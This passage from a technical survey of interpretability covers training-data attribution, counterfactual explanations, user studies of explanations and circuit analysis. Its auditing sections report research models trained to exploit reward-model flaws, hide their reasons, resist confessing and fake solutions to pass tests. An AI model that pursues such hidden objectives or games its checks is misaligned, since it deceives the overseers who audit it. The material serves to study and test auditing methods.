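| SPELL | The same | Chen and colleagues | 0.39–0.55 |

On Gemma-2B, the earlier methods did no better than chance. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because fixing the randomness means predicting how one particular model would have turned out, and TRAK is designed to average over several models. But it is also the more useful test for someone who wants to explain a particular model.

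MAGIC takes the compute of three to five training runs for every output explained, which is too much for pretraining a large model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the compute needed to explain many outputs. One pass back through training can measure a weighted mixture of outputs as easily as a single output, so their method, SPELL, measures 50 or 100 well-chosen mixtures and uses them to estimate the influences on 500 outputs. The table shows how much accuracy this loses. The effects of larger removals are also harder to predict. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the photographs instead of 1%, MAGIC's score fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

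### Fragility, and a different reading of the estimates

Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi reported in 2020 that influence functions in deep networks are fragile. How well the estimates matched the results of retraining depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of regularisation, the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian, and the test case.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, confirmed the mismatch but explained it differently. Three of the causes they identified are differences between what retraining does and what the formula describes:

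- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current weights.
- To make the Hessian invertible, practitioners add a constant to its diagonal, known as damping. This has the effect of holding the weights close to where they are.
- Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so retraining for longer changes the model for reasons unrelated to the removed example.

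The two remaining causes, treating a curve as a straight line and approximating the inverse Hessian, are errors in the ordinary sense, and they turned out to be much smaller. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes how the trained model would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to their current values. They removed 20 training examples one at a time from networks trained on handwritten digits and computed the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss:

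| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme values, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01. Either way, the estimates did not predict the results of retraining from scratch.

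Which reading of an influence score matters depends on the claim. Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF works well enough for finding mislabelled examples. The claim that a model would not know a novel's plot if its developer had left the novel out is about retraining, and an ordinary influence score is weak support for it. MAGIC's results suggest that this weakness came from how older methods approximated training, because a straight-line estimate predicts the effect of small removals well when the derivative is exact.

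### Do the top-ranked examples contain the evidence?

People who read a list of influential documents expect to find the relevant fact in them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this expectation by training small language models with and without the sentences that contained a property, such as a grammatical construction or both halves of a fact. They kept only the cases that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

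For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did, compared with at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

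A low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean the method failed. Removing the sentences about the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model seems to learn much of what it knows from indirect evidence. A sentence about Paris alone may therefore have helped. The study can't show how often this happens, because it didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked sentences.

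Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents containing invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Only these documents could have taught the model those facts. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, these figures fell to below 10% and 45%. BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did well throughout, although the rare invented names made its task easy.

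Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the choice of loss and to averaging over all of a document's tokens. The usual loss, −log p, has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When the model is 99% sure of the token that states the fact, this gradient is only a hundredth of what the alternative loss, −log(p/(1 − p)), would give. Averaging then dilutes this small signal with irrelevant tokens. In one setting with distracting documents, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss raised this to 35%, keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

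In one sense, the original low scores were correct. If 50 documents state a fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, just as switching off x1 in the toy network changes nothing while x2 is on. But the person asking usually wants to know which documents taught the fact as a group. On a separate benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents together and retrained the model. With both changes to the scoring, the resulting drop in accuracy grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, so the new scores were better at finding documents that matter jointly.

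Since the methods give different lists, a user could run several and report only the list that suits their case. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk. In a dispute over credit or copyright, the parties should agree on the method and the test before anyone sees the results. If retraining is feasible, the most convincing check is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain, and compare the effect with that of removing random ones.

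### Matching the output against the training text

OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool, finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. It searches a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary, and searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 comparisons. Starting from each word of the output, the tool finds the longest match, trims it to whole words, and discards any match contained in a longer one.

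A match alone can't establish that a model answered from rote memory, although Barez and colleagues describe this kind of search as a way to find out. In their example, a model writes a short biography of Celine Dion, and the tool matches the phrase "Born on March 30, 1968, in". Many biographies contain those words, so removing the matched page would probably not change the output. A common phrase could match even if the model composed it word by word from general patterns. A document can also affect an output without sharing any text with it. In another of their examples, a gradient-based method links an English-to-Chinese translation about a dog and a frisbee to training documents about a singer, which contain other English sentences followed by Chinese translations.

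A match proves that the text was available during training. This is often all a user needs, for instance to check whether a test question leaked into the training data or to find a source for a claim. A long and unusual match is also good evidence of memorisation. To show that a particular document caused the output, someone would still have to remove it and its near-copies and retrain the model.

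### Nearest neighbours

To find training examples that a model treats as similar to a new input, an analyst can record the model's activations on both and list the examples whose activations are closest to the input's. The list depends on the layer and the distance measure, and closeness can reflect information that the model doesn't use. In the toy network, the input (1, 0, 1) has the hidden activation (1, 1) and the output 2. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are both at a distance of 1 from (1, 1), but their outputs are 2 and 0.

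Nearest neighbours are also a poor guide to which training examples caused an output. In the model that predicts a mean, the training value 2 is identical to the test value, but removing the 1 raises the test loss more than twice as much as removing the 2. Koh and Liang found similarly that some training images of a 7 made a handwritten-digit classifier less likely to recognise another 7. Distance leaves out the training example's own loss, which matters because examples with higher loss pull on the weights more. It also leaves out the Hessian, which reflects how strongly the other data counteract that pull. In a network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Yu and colleagues ranked documents by the similarity of their final-layer activations, but rarely found the documents that had taught the model the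 fact this way.

Neighbours are more useful as a warning. If the closest training examples are all far away or have conflicting labels, the input is unfamiliar to the model or ambiguous.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A few well-chosen examples can describe a whole dataset, or everything a model puts in one class. In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed choosing a set of prototypes, which together resemble the data as closely as possible, and a set of criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

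The method needs a similarity function k(a, b). For the values 1, 2 and 6, suppose similarity is 1 for identical values and halves with each unit of distance. The average similarity to the whole dataset is 0.51 for the 1, 0.52 for the 2 and 0.36 for the 6, so the best single prototype is 2. To find the criticism, we subtract each remaining value's similarity to the prototype from its average similarity to the data. The gap is 0.51 − 0.5 = 0.01 for the 1 and 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30 for the 6, so the criticism is 6. Showing it alongside the prototype tells the reader that the data contains a value far from 2.

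When the similarity function uses raw inputs, the result describes the data and not the model. Using a model's activations makes the result depend on the model too, with the same caveats as for nearest neighbours.

### ProtoPNet: similarity built into the network

In *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey by Nguyen, Pham and Vo, prototype-based methods are those that explain a prediction by comparing the input with prototypes learned from the dataset. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced in 2019 for tasks such as identifying bird species. The network learns several prototypes per class, each a vector that training sets equal to the activation of a patch from a real training image. For a new image, it finds the patch whose activation is closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity:

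similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69 and a squared distance of 9 scores 0.11. The logit for each class is a weighted sum of these similarities. A user can therefore see, for example, that the network predicted a species because a patch of the image resembles the head in a training photograph, and how much that resemblance added to the score.

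Unlike a saliency map, this breakdown is part of the computation, so the contributions are exact. But a patch that "resembles" a prototype to the network may not look like it to a person, because the network measures resemblance as distance between activations. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's belly by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They also showed that JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could change the similarity scores substantially. The highlighted boxes can also mislead, because a patch's activation usually depends on pixels outside the box.

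One can check a match by altering the feature a person believes it is based on, such as the colour or shape of the head, and seeing whether the similarity falls. Compression and slight blurring should leave the similarity almost unchanged.

### Counterfactual explanations

For someone who wants a different decision, the useful example may be one that doesn't exist yet. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations explain automated decisions by describing the smallest change to the input that would have led to another outcome. For an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they search for the altered input x′ that minimises

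λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. To make features comparable, the distance d divides each feature's change by its typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation) and sums the results.

Suppose a bank computes a score as income/10 + savings/5, with both in thousands, and lends at a score of 5 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 scores 3 + 1 = 4. If only income can change, and its typical spread is 10, raising it by t spreads gives a score of 4 + t. The search minimises λ(1 − t)² + t, which has its minimum at t = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the result is an income of 35 and a score of 4.5, which the bank would still reject. With λ = 50, the result is an income of 39.9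 and a score of 4.99. The score stays below 5 however large λ is, so the analyst should set the target slightly above 5 and run the model on the final answer to check it.

A major strength of counterfactuals is that they are easy to verify. Running the model with an income of 40 tests the claim "with an income of 40, the model would have accepted". Searching over combinations of changes also handles redundant inputs. In the toy network, the search can switch off x1 and x2 together, whereas occlusion tests them one at a time.

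A counterfactual describes only how the model responds to a changed input, so an applicant who acts on it may still be rejected. Changing jobs to raise their income may also shorten their time with their current employer, which the model might count against them, and the bank may have retrained the model by the time they reapply. For image classifiers, the smallest change that alters the output is usually faint noise that no person would recognise as a reason, so the search has to be restricted to realistic images.

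### Many equally good answers

The loan applicant could also save more. Raising savings from 5 to 10 gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5, and the distance is one typical spread, the same as for raising income to 40. An income of 35 with savings of 7.5 has the same score and distance, as does every other mixture in between, so the formula ranks them all equally. If the typical spread of savings were 2.5 instead of 5, the savings route would have a distance of 2, and raising income alone would be the single best answer. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the analyst measures distance.

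A single counterfactual therefore shows one sufficient change but doesn't identify the reason for the decision. It also allows selective reporting. If moving to another postcode would also have been enough, a bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision and never mention the postcode.

In 2020, Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues proposed searching for several counterfactuals together, using an objective that rewards differences between them. An applicant can then choose the most practical option, if the search excludes impossible changes such as becoming younger. An auditor should instead search for changes to features the decision ought not to depend on, while holding everything else fixed.

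## Testing whether explanations help people and auditors

Deletion tests and similar checks measure whether an explanation matches the model, but a faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. A printout of every weight is perfectly faithful, but nobody could predict an output by reading it. Short explanations can also mislead. In the toy network, a correct attribution of 1 to x1 can wrongly suggest that switching off x1 alone would lower the output.

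A convincing explanation can do harm by making people trust wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right. A doctor working without explanations accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 86 decisions are correct. With a persuasive heatmap next to every answer, the doctor accepts all 80 right answers but rejects only 2 wrong ones. Correct decisions fall to 82, and the doctor accepts 18 wrong answers instead of 10.

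Researchers test usefulness in several ways. In a simulation test, people predict the model's output, and the experimenter compares their accuracy with and without explanations. In forward simulation, people predict the outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. In a planted-fault test, the experimenter trains a model to have a known fault and measures how often people find it. In a joint-decision test, people do the real task with the model's help, and the experimenter measures how accurate their final decisions are.

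### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both kinds of simulation test with 32 students. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another classified people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for other inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Separate test inputs matter because some explanations reveal the model's output. LIME's display, for instance, includes the model's predicted probability. Half the model's outputs in the test were wrong, so students couldn't do well just by working out the true label.

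Hase and Bansal tested LIME, prototypes, a path of edits leading to a counterfactual, Anchor (which gives a rule under which the prediction rarely changes), and a combination of all four. Only two of their 20 comparisons showed a gain clearly above zero. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from about 71% (95% interval 2 to 20), and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 10 points from about 63% (1 to 18). About one of the 20 comparisons would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped.

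An accurate explanation can be useless, as one failure in the counterfactual test shows. The model rated a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that containing this word is enough for a positive rating. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave the students no basis for predicting the model's rating.

Asking people whether an explanation is good doesn't replace testing whether it helps them. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings from students but didn't clearly improve accuracy. On the film reviews, one extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

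People may also improve through practice in a before-and-after design like this. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore assigned each of 1,150 online participants to only one condition. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. One control group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the model, to test whether any heatmap at all makes people pay more attention.

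The results depended heavily on the task:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last session, people trained without heatmaps predicted 63% of its outputs, and people trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84%.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** People trained without heatmaps reached 79% in the last session, and people trained with SmoothGrad reached 86%. Plain gradients did about as well overall as SmoothGrad, though they had been among the least useful methods for the huskies.
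- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** No method helped.

The unrelated heatmaps slightly lowered accuracy on the huskies and foxes, so the gains didn't come from extra attention.

Colin and colleagues also scored each method with a deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores weren't more useful, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. Their explanation is that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model's output, but not which property of that part mattered. Snow behind a husky is obvious once it is highlighted, but a highlighted fox's ear could matter for its shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked most alike in the fox task, although three tasks are few for a general rule.

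### Deciding together with the model

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier's label was correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the score. Others also saw the three training images of the predicted class whose activations were closest to the input's. A further group also saw a heatmap of prominent objects from a separate network unconnected to the classifier. A third of the images were adversarial, and the classifier had mislabelled half of the rest.

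| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Accuracy, 1,000 general categories | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did no better than a heatmap that contained no information about the classifier. Nearest neighbours helped with the general categories because the training images often looked different from the input when the label was wrong. They could mislead participants about dogs, because the neighbours of a wrongly labelled dog often belonged to an almost identical breed, and most participants couldn't tell the breeds apart.

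The comparison changed when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for natural images to match how often easy and hard cases occur. On the general categories, accepting labels automatically above a confidence threshold was then 80.8% accurate, and people who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%. People who saw heatmaps did up to 4 points better than that, but this group included people whose heatmap was made without the classifier. On dogs, only people who saw nearest neighbours beat the automatic rule (82.9% against 81.1%). In a follow-up with only 11 machine-learning researchers, participants also did better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%).

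### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

The participants in these studies knew what they had to predict or judge, but a developer checking a new model may not know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reproduced this situation by training image classifiers on data in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background accompanied one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class.

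They then showed 200 people dog-breed classifiers and asked how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
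| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Uninformed people who saw an explanation rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4, so the explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. People who saw influential training images were just as doubtful about the sound model. Only informed people given TCAV rejected the faulty model, and TCAV requires the user to name the concept in advance.

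Heatmaps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each gradient map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs with a tag, the similarity was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model relied on it. For X-rays of hands, the faulty model scored higher, but only slightly (0.65 against 0.56). *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, concludes that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues.

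### Shortcuts that heatmaps did reveal

Researchers have nevertheless found real faults in models by inspecting heatmaps. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that both did well on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to count but was reacting to the people around it. For pictures of horses, one model's LRP heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while some of the other's centred on the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the competition that used these photographs had overlooked the tags for years.

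The researchers then tested the explanation. Cutting out the tag lowered the second model's "horse" score but barely changed the first model's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the second model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The first model had its own shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they inspected heatmaps one by one for all 20 classes. They found it by grouping similar heatmaps automatically. One group of aeroplane pictures had its relevance along the border, where software had padded the images to make them square. Changing the padding changed the model's output considerably.

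In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models that are trained without task labels and reused for many tasks. (A journal published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) They used such a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from two sources. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But in the source that contained the COVID-19 cases, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19. They then applied an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It showed that the model treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar largely because both had text printed on them.

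The researchers also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects. Its pixel heatmaps mostly marked the real defects, but a breakdown by spatial frequency showed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. This suggested that the detector would do worse on smoother images. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method that removes fine detail from photographs, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

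### Why some searches succeed

Prior suspicion matters, but it can't fully explain why some searches succeeded and others failed, since nobody had told Lapuschkin and colleagues about the tags. Several other conditions also favoured the successful searches.

The researchers examined inputs that contained the shortcut. When Adebayo and colleagues looked only at images without it in one test, explanations of the faulty model gave little sign of a problem. Most of the shortcuts were also visible and confined to one place. No heatmap could reliably expose the blurred background, and Kauffmann and colleagues found the reliance on fine detail only by using frequencies instead of pixels as the units of explanation. Comparison with a second model or data source often made the fault easier to see.

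Most importantly, the researchers changed the input and ran the model again. Participants in the user study could only look and give a rating, so they couldn't tell from a heatmap alone whether a highlighted tag affected the model's output. Published successes show that heatmaps can lead an expert to a real fault, but not how often this happens, because researchers can't report shortcuts they failed to notice.

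### The blind auditing game

The participant studies described so far date from 2020 to 2022 and used classifiers that are tiny by current standards. More recent planted-fault tests use language models. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to hide its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

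Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. After exploring it freely, they received one example of its odd behaviour and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team without access to the training data failed. The key step was finding the few training documents that described the flaws. After that, a team could read the list in the documents or ask the model for it.

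One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which of the autoencoder's features were active, and then read the training text that activated them most. Anthropic later found the documents equally well with a simpler method, an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability than it first seemed.

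The autoencoder did have an advantage when auditors started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching for similar text returns only recipes, but features related to reward-model flaws were active while the model wrote such a recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. Other teams got useful hints without access to the model's internals. For example, they wrote the first words of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes revealed that the model was avoiding the subject of reward models.

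Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results. A handful of documents may not explain a real model's fault. The game also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer.

### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can start each audit with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the experiment many times. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and gave each version either weaker or stronger training against confessing, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

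| Tool given to the agent in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

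Asking many varied questions helped the agent more than white-box tools did, even on models where those tools improved its results. The easiest models to audit had been trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On both groups with the stronger training, success was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with the tools than with chat alone. On one model, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders and 1 of 16 without them, but two of the black-box techniques with a helper found it in 15.

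Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent didn't use well. In one case, the autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, closely related to the planted habit of faking solutions to pass tests, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the habit. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

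Results also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) reported audits of 163 models with planted biases. How well a model met a set of criteria for planting a bias validly predicted how much both black-box and white-box tools revealed about its bias. A tool's success rate on one set of planted faults may therefore not carry over to another set, or to faults that arise on their own.

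### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting faults. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers used thousands of such experiments as questions in a counterfactual simulation test, in which a second agent read the original conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changed it by at most 15.

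Some agents had only the conversation, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions on either of two target models. The result was the same with agents from three companies and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings, so weak agents probably don't explain it.

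The tools sometimes improved the agents' answers, but misleading outputs cancelled out the gains. The outputs usually included both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never described how the two were related. For edits that had an effect, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions, because an agent that can intervene could come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies to reading activations, not to causal tests. A user with access to the model should try the edit rather than predict its effect. Tools that read activations are more likely to be useful for suggesting which edit to try, but this test didn't measure that use.

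A capable language model used in place of people may predict the output by solving the task itself, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanation. A high score with explanations is therefore weak evidence that they help unless the same simulator scores lower without them.

### A minimal protocol

A team that wants to know whether an explanation method helps its own users or auditors needs at least the following:

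1. **A planted fault with proof that it works.** Train the fault into a model, then add and remove the cue to confirm that the output changes. Use more than one way of planting it, and include at least one cue that isn't visible in a single spot. Don't tell the investigators what to look for.
2. **A control group without explanations.** It should have the same model, inputs and time. For heatmaps, add a group that sees maps unrelated to the model. Telling an accuracy of 60% from one of 70% takes about 360 independent answers per group, if the study is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several answers from one person aren't independent, so the real number is higher.
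3. **A cheap competitor.** For images, show the nearest training examples. For language models, search the training data by meaning, or have a helper model write many varied questions. If the investigators can run the model, let them test edits directly.
4. **Models with nothing wrong.** All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so its success rates can't show how often an agent would accuse a sound model.

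Testing only faulty models can make a tool look helpful even when it lowers auditors' overall accuracy. Suppose auditors examine 20 faulty and 20 sound models. Without the tool, they flag 12 of the faulty models and 4 of the sound ones. With it, they flag 16 and 12. A study with only the faulty models would show success rising from 60% to 80%, but across all 40 models, correct verdicts fall from 28 to 24.

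## When circuit analysis is needed and what it costs

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested often identified both a feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but almost never how one led to the other. Circuit analysis is meant to find that link, but it works in fewer cases than the coarse-grained methods, and its results also need checking.

### Finding the circuit in the toy network

Most circuit analyses follow five steps:

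1. Choose the units. These can be neurons, attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) or features from a sparse autoencoder.
2. Choose a behaviour, a number that measures it, such as a difference between two logits, and a contrasting input on which the behaviour is absent.
3. Ablate each unit or connection, or patch it. Patching means running the network on one input while giving a component the activation it had on another.
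4. Keep the connections that change the number by more than some threshold, and prune the rest.
5. Test the remaining circuit on inputs that played no part in finding it.

In the toy network, the earlier ablations at (1, 0, 1) were also patches with values from (0, 0, 0), and they showed that h1 affects y and h2 doesn't. The next step is to cut the connections from x1, x2 and x3 one at a time and test each cut on all eight input combinations. Cutting x1 → h1 changes y when x1 is on and x2 is off, and cutting x2 → h1 changes y when x2 is on and x1 is off. Cutting x3 → h2 never changes y. The circuit is therefore x1 → h1, x2 → h1 and h1 → y. Since h1 is 1 when either x1 or x2 is on, it computes "x1 or x2".

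No single coarse-grained result showed this rule. Integrated Gradients gave attributions of 1, 1 and 0 at (1, 1, 1), but it would give the same attributions for a network that computes x1 + x2, which also outputs 2 there. Running the toy network on all eight possible inputs would have revealed the rule without examining its internals, but a network with 30 on/off inputs has about a billion input combinations.

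### How pruning can lose half the answer

Suppose the analyst tests only the input (1, 1, 1) and replaces each cut connection's signal with the 0 it would carry at (0, 0, 0). Cutting x1 → h1 leaves y at 2 because x2 is still on, so the analyst prunes that connection. Cutting x2 → h1 now lowers y to 0, so that connection stays. The remaining circuit, x2 → h1 → y, ignores x1. If the analyst starts with x2 instead, the remaining circuit ignores x2. Both circuits reproduce the output at (1, 1, 1), but the first outputs 0 at (1, 0, 1), where the real network outputs 2.

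Widely used methods can make this mistake. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes ACDC, an automatic method from 2023, as removing connections one by one and keeping those whose removal has a large enough effect. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a connection's signal by the gradient. At (1, 1, 1) the gradients for x1 and x2 are both 0, so EAP would prune both. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does, and would give each connection a score of 1.

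Using varied inputs prevents the error, because cutting either connection changes the output on at least one of the eight inputs. Another check is to cut everything and restore one connection from the inputs at a time. At (1, 1, 1), restoring either x1 or x2 raises y from 0 to 2, so this check detects both connections. In a network that needs x1 and x2 together, restoring one alone would do nothing, but removing either would lower the output. It is therefore best to test both removing and restoring connections.

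### Choosing units in a language model

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers still use, has about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and layers. But *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that whole heads and layers, like many neurons, each perform many unrelated functions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

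Sparse autoencoders try to undo this. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature strengths aᵢ, most of them 0, and a decoder rebuilds h by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in those amounts. In a simple version, the strengths can't be negative, the directions have length 1, and training minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ × Σ aᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, for a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 times the third, for a penalty of 2λ, so training favours using the third feature alone. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

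The dictionaries also have faults. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed.

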